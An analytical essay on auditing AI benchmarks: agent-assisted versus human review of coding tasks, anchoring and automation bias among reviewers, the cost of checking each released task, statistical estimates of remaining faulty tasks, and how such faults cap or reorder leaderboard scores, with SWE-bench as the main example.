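OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) compares human review with agent-assisted review. It audits SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks in which a model must add a feature to an existing codebase. A program extracted these tasks from the histories of code repositories, so the audit doesn't measure the error rate of model-written tasks.

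An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' earlier attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these 286 in two ways. In the agent-assisted review, Codex-based agents that could open the repository and run the tests examined each task several times independently. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the human review, experienced software engineers learned the benchmark's goals, fault categories and known edge cases, and then five of them reviewed each task.

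| | Agent-assisted review | Five-engineer review |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks labeled as having tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The two reviews could disagree about many individual tasks even though their totals are fairly close. They would agree on at most 237 of 286 tasks, for a kappa of at most about 0.51, and only if the engineers also judged all 200 tasks in the first group broken. The engineers' judgments about the type of fault overlapped with the agent-assisted categories in 74% of cases.

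It isn't clear which review was more accurate. OpenAI considers the agent-assisted labels conservative, because the engineers found the same broad problems and often additional ones. But the engineers may have been too strict. They saw only flagged tasks, and people who know a task has been flagged are likely to expect a fault. "Not broken" was not their most common label for any flagged task. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without identifying them would have shown how often the engineers call an ordinary task broken.

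It would also have given an estimate of what the filter missed. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both percentages leave out any faults in them. If 10% of the unflagged tasks were broken, the true total would be about 45 tasks, or 6 percentage points, higher. Tests that check too little are especially likely to be missing from the count. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, but a weak test lets bad attempts pass, leaving fewer failures to examine. Even among the flagged tasks, the engineers found this fault more than twice as often as the agent-assisted review did.

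People made the final decision in both reviews, so comparing the reviews does not simply compare people with a model. The number of people who looked at each task also differed. The researcher started from the agents' summaries, whereas the engineers judged each task before seeing any of the filter's analysis. This difference in order could explain some of the gap between 200 and 249.

### How a model's answer sways a reviewer

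People who see a suggested answer first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. When the suggestion comes from a machine, they may also trust it too much, which is known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag. A reviewer of benchmark tasks could make either error, rejecting a sound task because an audit agent flagged it or accepting a faulty one because the agent did not.

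Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the strength of this effect. They had 410 crowd workers label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as what persuaded someone to get a vaccine. In the main experiment, five people labeled each of 200 excerpts. Some worked unaided, and others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted on the form. Without suggestions, 40% of GPT-4's labels matched labels chosen by a majority of annotators. With suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, and telling people that the labels came from an AI did not prevent the increase.

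Showing annotators GPT-4's suggestions made the model appear more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the human labels using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Its score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text, although GPT-4's own answers were identical. A benchmark builder who shows reviewers an audit agent's findings and then uses their verdicts to measure the agent's precision would have the same problem. Annotators who saw the suggestions also agreed with each other more. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. A high kappa between reviewers who have read the same model's report is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

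The workers were not experts, and the themes were open to interpretation. An experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, is closer to benchmark auditing, though it used an older model. They planted faults in small programs and had 29 professional developers carry out 72 reviews, some from scratch and some starting from a review by ChatGPT. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly commented on lines it had already mentioned. They found a median of 50% of the planted faults, the same as developers who worked alone. ChatGPT's reviews had already identified 42% of the faults on average, so the developers added little.

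The task in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is even closer to checking a proposed reference solution. Its 2,784 participants each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure supposedly extracted from each table by an AI was correct. The researchers wrote the wrong figures themselves to resemble real model errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of figures that broke a written rule about what counts as valid. This is worrying for agent benchmarks because a reference solution that violates a policy also breaks a written rule.

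Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to supply the correct value whenever they marked a figure wrong. These participants marked fewer figures wrong, so they missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy did not fall. GroundAct similarly makes rejecting more work than accepting, since a reviewer must write a reason to reject a scenario but can accept it with three clicks. Requiring a sentence for acceptance too would even out the effort. The reviewer could, for instance, write down a route that solves the scenario.

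A bonus for the most accurate participants made no consistent difference. Attitudes mattered more, as participants who were skeptical of AI caught more of the errors. Expertise also helps, but it may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

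### Judging first, and what it costs

To fix this, OpenAI had its engineers form a judgment from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before opening the filter's analysis. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels text in several languages, follows the same order. It still found the model useful afterwards, because the model flagged some examples that people had missed.

OpenAI does not report how long its reviews took, but the other experiments give some idea of the time involved. A reviewer who judges first has to do a full unaided review and then read the model's analysis, but showing the analysis first did not save time in these experiments. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, partly because they had an extra question to answer. Tufano and colleagues' developers averaged 42 minutes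 unaided and 56 minutes when they started from ChatGPT's review. Even when the supplied review listed every planted fault, they averaged 57 minutes, since they still had to check each comment against the code. The differences between the developers' averages were not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is only that showing the analysis first saved no time.

A more serious drawback is that people become attached to their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and false news headlines. When an AI disagreed with a person's initial judgment, the person rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong, but adopted it only 34% of the time if it was right. An engineer who has already declared a task sound may dismiss a real fault in the same way.

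Berger and colleagues propose sending each disagreement between a person and the AI to a second person who has seen neither answer. This tiebreaker sided with a correct AI 71% of the time but rejected an incorrect one only 47% of the time. Overall, the method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

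Whether the tiebreaker is worth using depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees. Call this share $s$. Compared with letting the first person decide, the tiebreaker gains $0.71 - 0.34 = 0.37$ when the model is right and loses $0.80 - 0.47 = 0.33$ when it is wrong, so it comes out ahead if

$$0.37\,s > 0.33\,(1 - s)$$

which means that $s$ must be above about 47%. In Berger and colleagues' data it was about 62%. Audit agents may not reach this level. When Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra audited finance tasks for Chen and colleagues, fewer than half of each model's flags were right. The rates for benchmark reviewers could be quite different from those for dermatologists, so a builder would do well to measure them on a small batch before choosing a method.

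Independent judgment also works only if reviewers take their first verdict seriously. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory checks can become "ceremonial". A reviewer might enter a quick guess just to unlock the model's analysis. Requiring some written evidence with the first verdict makes this harder.

Agents that review tasks may need the same protection. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change an agent's verdict even when the agent can inspect the evidence itself. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections, so an audit agent that can't see a filter's output may also miss some.

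OpenAI's engineers saw the reference solution before making up their minds, so their judgments were not fully independent. That solution came from a real repository in SWE-Bench Pro, but in a generated benchmark it is usually a model's answer. A reviewer who reads it first may check whether its steps make sense instead of asking whether the instruction allows a different answer. GroundAct avoided this because its agent produced the reference solutions only after people had finished. Where the solution already exists, the reviewer can sketch an answer from the instruction and environment alone, then open the reference solution and grader, and read any audit report last. None of these experiments tested that order on agent tasks.

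## What checking costs per usable task

Careful review is slow, and a builder pays to review rejected candidates as well as accepted ones. Calculating the cost per task in the finished dataset helps when planning a benchmark or comparing two pipelines.

### A formula for the cost

Let $g$ be the cost of generating one candidate and $m$ the cost of screening it by program and by model. A share $s$ of the candidates survives screening. Each survivor goes to $k$ reviewers, who each spend $t$ hours on it at an hourly pay of $w$, and a share $a$ of the reviewed candidates passes. The cost per released task is

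$$\frac{g + m + s\,k\,t\,w}{s\,a}$$

The numerator is the average spending on one candidate, and the denominator is the chance that a candidate ends up in the benchmark. If another check follows the human review, as in GroundAct, $a$ must be the share that passes both.

It is easier to see what the formula implies after splitting it in two:

$$\frac{g + m}{s\,a} + \frac{k\,t\,w}{a}$$

The first term is the machine cost and the second is the reviewing cost. The second term doesn't depend on the survival share $s$, so screening lowers the reviewing cost per released task only if it raises $a$. A screen that threw out half the candidates at random would halve both the number of reviews and the number of released tasks.

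### From $3 to $435

GroundAct reports enough detail to calculate the reviewing cost. Wang and colleagues paid reviewers $20 an hour, and two reviewers each spent an average of three to four minutes on every one of the 1,804 scenarios. At 3.5 minutes per review, this comes to about 210 hours and $4,200, or $2.81 for each of the 1,500 released scenarios. The cost per released scenario is $2.41 at three minutes and $3.21 at four. Each of the five reviewers handled about 720 scenarios, roughly a week's work.

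Training and adjudication are extra. Training five people for four hours takes 20 hours of paid time, or $400, which adds 27 cents per scenario. Wang and colleagues do not report how long the senior researcher took to settle the 204 disagreements. At 15 minutes each, they would have taken 51 hours, about a quarter of the time spent on all the ordinary reviews, and presumably at higher pay.

GroundAct's scenarios are short and its reviewers were graduate students. For contrast, suppose two specialists each spend an hour on every candidate task at $60 an hour and accept 27.6% of candidates, the share that survived review in SkillGenBench. This case is only illustrative, because the hours and pay are assumptions and the 27.6% comes from a process that sent some tasks back for repair.

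| | GroundAct | Illustrative long task | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers per candidate | 2 | 2 | none |
| Time per review | 3.5 minutes | 1 hour | × 17 |
| Hourly pay | $20 | $60 | × 3 |
| Share of reviewed candidates released | 83.1% | 27.6% | × 3 |
| Reviewing cost per released task | $2.81 | $435 | × 155 |

Most of the increase comes from the time per review. A builder usually can't do much about review time or specialists' rates, but better screening can raise the acceptance rate. Suppose every candidate in the illustrative case goes straight to reviewers, and the builder then adds a screen that removes only tasks the reviewers would have rejected. If this raises the acceptance rate to 50%, the reviewing cost falls from $435 to $240 per released task. Each released task still takes about 3.6 candidates, so the builder could spend up to $54 on screening each candidate and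 still break even.

The formula also assumes that the builder throws rejected candidates away. This makes sense in GroundAct, where replacing a scenario costs less than almost any repair by hand. But when a replacement costs $435, a $180 repair (an hour of work and two more reviews) is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 41%. This may be partly why SkillGenBench repaired faulty tasks when it could.

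### What the model calls cost

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed published prices. It is a benchmark of 300 household tasks for teams of agents. Each agent has private information and can send only a few messages, so the team succeeds only if its members work out what the others need to know. A coding agent writes the tasks. Programs check each task's formal goal, two other models score the task, and a trial run with all private information revealed confirms that agents can physically carry it out.

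The table lists these costs alongside figures from four projects described earlier. In two rows, the figure is the total cost divided by the number of tasks.

| Source | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Juneja and colleagues | One attempt to generate a task | $0.52 |
| | One task that passes generation | $0.74 |
| | One task kept in the benchmark | $9.70 |
| Lv and colleagues | One training task that passes machine checks | $0.93–1.01 |
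| Chen and colleagues | One finished task (median) | 24.4 million tokens |
| Tu and colleagues | Audit of one existing task by five models | under $0.30 |
| Cui and colleagues | One attempt at one task by a frontier model | over $6 |

For EnactToM, a finished task costs 13 times as much as a generated one, because later filters discard about 12 of every 13 generated tasks. Juneja and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of $1 to $10 per benchmark-quality task, depending on how strict the acceptance criteria are. At $9.70 each, the 300 tasks would cost about $2,900 in model calls, less than GroundAct's reviewers cost.

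The strictness seems worth paying for. When Juneja and colleagues removed the trial run, 51% of the tasks were physically unsolvable, even for agents with full information. In a pipeline that spends $120 on human review per candidate, skipping the trial run would waste about half the review budget.

Lv and colleagues' figure of about a dollar per task for their ScaleCUA pipeline needs similar care. They generated over 24,000 tasks, but fewer than 3,000 passed every filter and entered the final training pool. If the dollar is the price of each generated task, each task in the final pool cost about $8, close to EnactToM's figure. No person checked these tasks one by one either. When experts examined 160 attempts, they agreed with the generated graders' verdicts on 82.5%, so about one verdict in six was wrong. Such errors probably matter less in a training set than in a benchmark.

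Chen and colleagues measured VADE's research tasks in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that companies charge for. Half of the tasks used between 17.7 and 34.1 million tokens. Building the reference analysis, deriving it a second time, and reviewing and repairing the task used 34% of the total, compared with 28% for finding and selecting ideas. The orchestrator, the model that hands out each step and decides whether to repair or drop a candidate, used 88% of all tokens. To limit spending on bad candidates, Chen and colleagues allow a task at most five repairs after the final reviews and drop any candidate that costs more than four times the median for its batch.

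*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports the tokens used and the amounts charged when models judged recordings of long computer tasks. For the three strongest commercial models, the charges work out to $0.44 to $1.19 per million input tokens. At those rates, the tokens for a VADE task would cost about $11 to $29. The true figure could fall outside this range because VADE ran mainly on a different model, and because the rate depends on how much text the model writes and how much earlier input it reuses at a discount.

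Switching to a small model would save less than its price suggests. In Chen and colleagues' trial, the small model Qwen3.8-27B used about 1.8 times as many input tokens and 3.8 times as many output tokens as the original run on the steps they could compare.

A dollar estimate also helps in deciding how to handle false alarms, which made up nine of Claude Fable 5.2's 14 flags on finance tasks. If an expert spends an hour on each flag at $60 an hour, checking all 14 costs $840, or about $93 for each sound task saved. Generating replacements would be several times cheaper, but rejecting every flagged task could gradually remove the kinds of task that the auditing model misreads.

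The audit is the cheapest item in the table only because its figure excludes the cost of having someone read the results. An expert paid $60 an hour who spent five minutes on each of the 383 findings from the five models would cost about $1,900, compared with less than $15 for the models. In the formula, the audit belongs in $m$ and the reading in the reviewing term.

Trial runs are the machine cost most likely to grow. Agents average about 17 rounds of work on each of Cui and colleagues' natural disaster tasks, and running one frontier model on all 405 tasks costs more than $2,500. Running three models three times each to see which tasks are too easy or impossible could therefore cost over $50 per candidate task. An EnactToM task costs much less to evaluate, between 0.2 and 26 cents depending on the model. A builder can reduce the cost of trial runs by trying each task on a weaker model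 first and running the expensive models only on tasks that pass.

### How the balance shifts with longer tasks

Few review times for long tasks have been published, and the most complete ones come from human-made data. For AgentHorizon, professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions, such as two versions of a design job that differ in one requirement, and recorded themselves carrying out both. They were not allowed to use AI. The median recording has 121 steps, and recordings usually involve two applications.

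| Stage | Hours per recording | Total hours for 850 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the instruction and recording the task | 4.00 | 3,400 |
| First review | 1.70 | 1,445 |
| Review of the failure type | 0.25 | 212.5 |
| Second-stage review | 1.20 | 1,020 |
| All stages | 7.15 | 6,077.5 |

Lù and colleagues do not give the pay rate. At $20 an hour, a recording would cost $143, including $63 for review. At $60 an hour, it would cost $429, including $189 for review.

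AgentHorizon's recordings last 166 hours in total, or just under 12 minutes each, and the reviews of each one took 3.15 hours, about 16 times as long. In GroundAct, the two reviews of a scenario took about seven minutes together, and the reference solutions average nine steps. AgentHorizon's recordings have about 13 times as many steps and took 27 times as long to review, even though many of their steps are single clicks. This suggests that review time grows at least as fast as task length, though two projects with such different checks can't establish a general rule. One likely reason is that a reviewer has to compare distant parts of a long task, for example to confirm that the shape drawn at step 38 is the one the instruction asked for.

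In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers took 42 minutes to review a small program unaided. At that rate, the 1,430 engineer reviews in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro would have taken about 1,000 hours, and the benchmark's codebases are much larger than the programs in the experiment.

For short tasks, the machine cost can easily exceed the reviewing cost. With two reviewers and every task accepted, the reviewing cost passes EnactToM's machine cost of $9.70 once each review takes about 15 minutes at $20 an hour, or about five minutes at $60 an hour. Most long agent tasks take much longer than that to review, so reviewing makes up most of the cost. Model costs also rise with task length, but from a much lower base. In AgentHorizon, judging a recording with a commercial model cost between 9 and 66 cents, compared with $63 for the human reviews even at the lower pay rate.

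The models were not an adequate replacement. The best of them, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, accepted 71.8% of the correct recordings and rejected 90.0% of the incorrect ones on the harder part of the benchmark. A builder who used it as the only check on similar material would discard more than a quarter of the correct work and accept a tenth of the faulty work. It could still help choose which tasks people should check first.

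### When writing by hand costs no more

AgentHorizon's hours also indicate roughly how much work a builder can save by having a model write the tasks. If a model had produced all the instructions and recordings without any human work, and people had reviewed them just as thoroughly, the human work per candidate would have fallen from 7.15 hours to 3.15, a saving of 56%.

The saving per released task depends on how many candidates pass. People's own work was far from perfect, since Lù and colleagues kept only 523 of the 850 recordings (62%) as examples of a correctly completed task. (They also swapped the instructions within each pair to make 850 examples of failure, which needed no new recordings.) Counting only the correct examples, the hand-made data took $7.15/0.615 \approx 11.6$ hours for each one kept. Model-made data would take $3.15/a$ hours, so the two methods need the same amount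 of human time when

$$a = \frac{3.15}{11.6} \approx 27\%$$

This is almost exactly SkillGenBench's acceptance rate. The match is a coincidence, and the two benchmarks collect different things, but it shows that a model can write every task without saving any human time. At GroundAct's acceptance rate of 83.1%, the same reviews would take 3.8 hours per released task, about a third of the time needed to make one by hand.

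A model-written benchmark may also need less human review. AgentHorizon's reviewers had to judge a full recording, but a program can sometimes replay a generated solution and confirm the final state. People then need to check only what the program can't, such as whether the instruction is clear. For long tasks, shortening the review this way saves more money than using a cheaper generator would.

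### Costs that papers usually leave out

Published prices tend to cover the final production run. Juneja and colleagues say their figures include only the runs reported in the paper, so the $9.70 leaves out three other pieces of work. Before those runs, they found that early tasks gave agents private instructions that spelled out how to cooperate, and changed the pipeline to prevent it. They also rated 50 tasks by hand to set the pass marks for the judge models, and checked another 50 to see whether they needed as much reasoning about other agents as intended.

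Reported costs can also leave out computing. Lù and colleagues list a cost of zero for the open-weight models they ran themselves, because no company charged them per call, but those models ran on H100s, which are expensive data-center processors. Pipelines like ScaleCUA's also need machines that can run a hundred or more containers at once.

Checking costs more than the reviewers' wages. Someone also has to recruit them, write the guidelines, build the reviewing software and answer questions, and an outside vendor will charge for this work. Estimates of the hours needed can also be far too low. AgentHorizon's original estimate was 1,960 hours, less than a third of the final total. The extra review passes added during calibration, to which Lù and colleagues attribute the overrun, can explain at most part of it, because all the reviews together took about 2,700 hours and the overrun was about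 4,100.

Many of these are fixed costs, which the formula leaves out. If they total $F$ and the benchmark has $N$ released tasks, they add $F/N$ to the cost of each. GroundAct's $400 of training is negligible over 1,500 scenarios, but over 100 it would come to $4 each, more than the reviews cost. Engineering is usually a much larger expense. An engineer who spends 500 hours on a pipeline at $60 an hour adds $30,000, or $100 per task for a benchmark the size of EnactToM, which is ten times the cost of the model calls. Generating more tasks lowers the fixed cost per task, but not the cost of reviewing each additional one.

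## Estimating the errors that remain and their effect on scores

Some faulty tasks will reach the released dataset however thoroughly the builder checks them. The builder can closely inspect a random sample to estimate a plausible range for the remaining error rate, then use that range to work out how far the scores may be off.

### From a checked sample to a range

In VoiceAgentBench, the set of generated voice requests, annotators found 11 faulty entries in a random sample of 507, or 2.2%. A different random sample would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the 2.2% needs an interval around it. If reviewers find a share $\hat r$ of $n$ sampled tasks faulty, the Wilson interval runs between

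$$\frac{\hat r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$, intervals made this way contain the true rate for about 95% of samples. For VoiceAgentBench the interval is 1.2% to 3.8%. Jain and colleagues describe the sample as about 9% of the dataset, which implies roughly 5,600 entries, of which probably 70 to 210 are faulty. Their current version has 6,134 entries, so the same interval would give 75 to 235 faulty entries.

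The width of the interval depends almost entirely on the number of tasks checked. A sample of 507 would be nearly as informative about a dataset of 500,000 entries as about one of 5,600.

Experts found problems in 12 of 186 finance tasks from VADE, the pipeline that derives each answer twice, and in 1 of 50 law tasks. The problem rate in the law sample is about a third of the rate in the finance sample, but the samples are so small that the true rates may be the same. The confidence intervals are 3.7% to 10.9% for finance and 0.4% to 10.5% for law.

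When reviewers find no faults, a simpler calculation gives an upper limit. If the true rate is $r$, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen tasks are all sound is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 300 tasks makes a rate above 1% unlikely. A clean sample of 100 leaves room for 3%, which in a benchmark the size of GroundAct would be 45 of the 1,500 scenarios.

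These formulas assume that errors in sampled tasks are independent. GroundAct has about 11 task instances per scenario, and one wrong weight can cause errors in several of them. A reviewer who checks every instance in 50 scenarios should therefore use $n = 50$ rather than 550.

### Sampling each type of task

A low overall fault rate can hide a high rate in one category. Only 5.2% of VoiceAgentBench's entries require a chain of dependent tool calls, so a random sample of 507 would contain about 26 of them. If all 26 were sound, that type's fault rate could still be as high as about 11%, by the rule of three. If all 11 faults found in the sample were among the 26, the rate would be about 42%. Jain and colleagues do not report which types the faulty entries belonged to, so either is possible.

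It is better to sample each type separately and then weight the results by size. Suppose a benchmark has 900 simple tasks and 100 complex ones. Reviewers check 100 simple tasks and find 2 faulty, then check 50 complex tasks and find 8 faulty. Pooling the samples gives 10 in 150, or 6.7%, which is too high because the complex tasks are overrepresented. The weighted estimate is

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 16\% = 3.4\%$$

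The complex tasks have eight times the fault rate of the simple ones, and this difference may matter more than the average rate.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It assumes that the reviewers judged every sampled task correctly. If they catch a share $s$ of faulty tasks and wrongly flag a share $f$ of sound ones, the rate they observe is

$$q = s\,r + f(1-r), \quad\text{so}\quad r = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

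If VoiceAgentBench's annotators caught 70% of the faults and never flagged a sound entry, the observed 2.2% would mean a true rate of 3.1%. If they caught half, the true rate would be 4.3%, which is outside the interval. False flags lower the estimated true rate, and their effect is large when faults are rare. With 70% of faults caught and 2% of sound entries wrongly flagged, the true rate would be only about 0.2%.

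A builder can measure $s$ by planting known faults in the sample, although these may be easier to spot than natural ones. Comparing two independent reviewers also gives a rough estimate. One reviewer of VADE's finance tasks flagged 14 and the other flagged 5, with 4 in common, so the first caught 4 of the second's 5, or 80%. If the first reviewer caught 80% of all faulty tasks, there would be $14/0.8 = 17.5$ in total, compared with the 15 that the two flagged between them. However, these counts are very small, and three of the flags were false alarms. Reviewers also tend to miss the same subtle faults, which makes the estimate too low.

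Even careful reviews leave faults behind. An earlier revision of GSM8K, a human-written set of school mathematics questions, marked 88 of 997 questions invalid. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, had an expert check 50 suspicious questions, and the expert found 16 invalid ones that the revision had missed. The comparison is a little unfair to the revision, because Truong and colleagues also counted grading failures, which the revision did not cover.

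Truong and colleagues inspected the first 100 questions and found about 30 invalid. In about 28 of those, the question and answer were sound, but the grader had rejected correct answers because of their format. In one case it accepted \$7 and failed \$7.00.

VoiceAgentBench's 2.2% also excludes grading errors. In a separate check of about 400 model responses, Jain and colleagues found that their GPT-4o-mini judge disagreed with the human majority on 7.6%. The judge probably distorts the scores more than the reference solutions do, although the 2.2% is a rate of faulty entries and the 7.6% is a rate of wrong verdicts on individual responses.

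### What faulty tasks do to a score

The simplest case is a faulty task that rejects every valid solution. Let $e$ be the share of such tasks, and let $p$ be a model's true pass rate, meaning the share of sound tasks it solves. The model fails all the faulty tasks, so its score is

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,p$$

No model can score above $1-e$, and the gap between any two models shrinks by the same factor. For one model that solves 95% of sound tasks and another that solves 85%:

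| Faulty share | Highest possible score | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| 5% | 95% | 90.3% | 80.8% | 9.5 points |
| 16% | 84% | 79.8% | 71.4% | 8.4 points |
| 30% | 70% | 66.5% | 59.5% | 7.0 points |

Dead tasks don't change the order of the models, and they reduce precision only modestly. A 500-task benchmark with 16% dead tasks separates models about as well as one with 420 sound tasks.

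The more serious harm is that people misread the scores. A reader who sees 79.8% will assume that the model still fails a fifth of such tasks, when it actually fails one in twenty. Developers may then spend months trying to eliminate failures that no model can avoid.

### When faults change the order

Faulty tasks don't always reject everything. Some accept any attempt, and others accept only solutions written in a particular way. If a model passes a share $g$ of the faulty tasks, its score becomes

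$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,p + e\,g$$

The earlier formula is the case where $g = 0$. If every model has the same $g$, their ranking stays the same. The ranking can reverse when a weaker model does better on the faulty tasks.

Suppose 20% of the tasks are faulty. Model A solves 90% of the sound tasks but passes only 10% of the faulty ones, so it scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$. Model B solves 85% of the sound tasks and passes 40% of the faulty ones, so it scores 76%. Model B scores two points higher overall even though Model A is five points better on the sound tasks.

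In general, B overtakes A when

$$e\,(g_B - g_A) > (1-e)(p_A - p_B)$$

If only 5% of tasks are faulty, B would need a 95-point advantage on them to erase a five-point deficit on the rest, which is hardly possible. It would need a 19-point advantage to erase a one-point deficit, which is quite plausible. A low fault rate is therefore unlikely to erase large differences between models, but it could erase the narrow ones at the top of a leaderboard.

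A grader that favors one format can create such an advantage. A model that writes prices with cents would lose points on many GSM8K questions where a model that rounds them would not. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the questions were revised and second from the top afterwards.

### Why faults gather among failed tasks

Strong models leave few sound tasks unsolved, so the faulty ones make up more and more of what they fail. If faulty tasks reject everything, their share of a model's failures is

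$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-p)}$$

If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty and models always fail them, faulty tasks cause about 10% of the failures of a model that solves half of the sound tasks. That share rises to 21% for a model that solves 80% of the sound tasks, and to 51% for one that solves 95%.

The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a human-made set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real bug in a Python project and pass hidden tests. Three software experts reviewed each task before the set was released in 2024. By early 2026 the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limits in the models or flaws in the tasks explained the slow progress.

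For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. A further team rechecked every issue they raised. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of one particular solution. One task asks for a tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description.
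- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. One description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

At least 16.4% of the benchmark (82 of 500 tasks) is flawed by this standard. The true figure may be higher because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks.

### Why an earlier estimate was lower

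Eight months earlier, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 put the invalid share of the benchmark at about 6%. Extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

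The lower of these figures corresponds to about 30 faulty tasks, compared with OpenAI's 82. OpenAI's pool was 1.6 times as large and its fault rate was 1.7 times as high, so the two contribute about equally to the difference. Chance is unlikely to explain the higher rate, because the 95% interval for 14 in 40 is 22% to 50%. An intentionally looser standard at Epoch AI doesn't explain it either, since Brand and Denain say they counted doubtful cases as errors to get an upper bound. OpenAI may have found more faults because it had more engineers checking. The choice of reviewer also changed the result in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

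Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives the 5–10% estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Scores above the ceiling

Newer models score above 83.6%, the highest score possible if the 82 flawed tasks rejected every solution. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's own documents, lists scores of 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 93.9% for Mythos Preview, 95.0% for Fable 5 and 95.5% for Mythos 5. Even if Mythos 5 solved all 418 other tasks, it must also have passed about 60 of the 82 flawed ones, so $g$ is at least 0.73.

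One explanation is that models have seen the original fixes in their training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly specify, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. If so, a model that has memorized more open-source code would gain an advantage on faulty tasks, which can reverse the ranking of models.

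Memory may not be the whole explanation. According to *SWE-bench*, a summary of Anthropic's published evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic argues that contamination does not account for that model's gains. A strong model might also guess an unstated name from the conventions of the surrounding code. Either way, a builder can't assume that $g$ is zero, and should look at how models pass the faulty tasks before using $1-e$ as a ceiling.

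### Inspect failures first, but don't estimate from them

A builder who can check only 100 tasks will usually find the most faults by choosing tasks that strong models fail. In OpenAI's audit, 59.4% of the tasks in that group were flawed. It would be a mistake to apply that rate to the whole benchmark, which would give an estimate of 297 flawed tasks, because the tasks that strong models fail are usually more likely to be flawed than the rest.

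To estimate the overall error rate, the builder should also check a random sample of the tasks that models solve. Suppose OpenAI had also checked 60 of the remaining 362 tasks and found nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to about 5% of the 362, or 18 tasks, could still be faulty. The total number of faulty tasks would then be between 82 and 100, or 16% to 20% of the benchmark.

That second sample can also catch false acceptances, which rarely show up among the failures. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed patches that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject a patch for poor style as well as for a bug, so not all of these are false acceptances. A 2025 analysis by Yu and colleagues, cited in Wang and colleagues' paper on Auto Benchmark Audit, gives a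 narrower estimate that 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks have insufficient tests.

Deleting only the faulty tasks found among failures also biases the corrected scores upward, because tasks wrongly marked as passed remain in the benchmark. Scores rise whenever an audit removes mostly failed tasks, as they did by an average of 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified after Auto Benchmark Audit.

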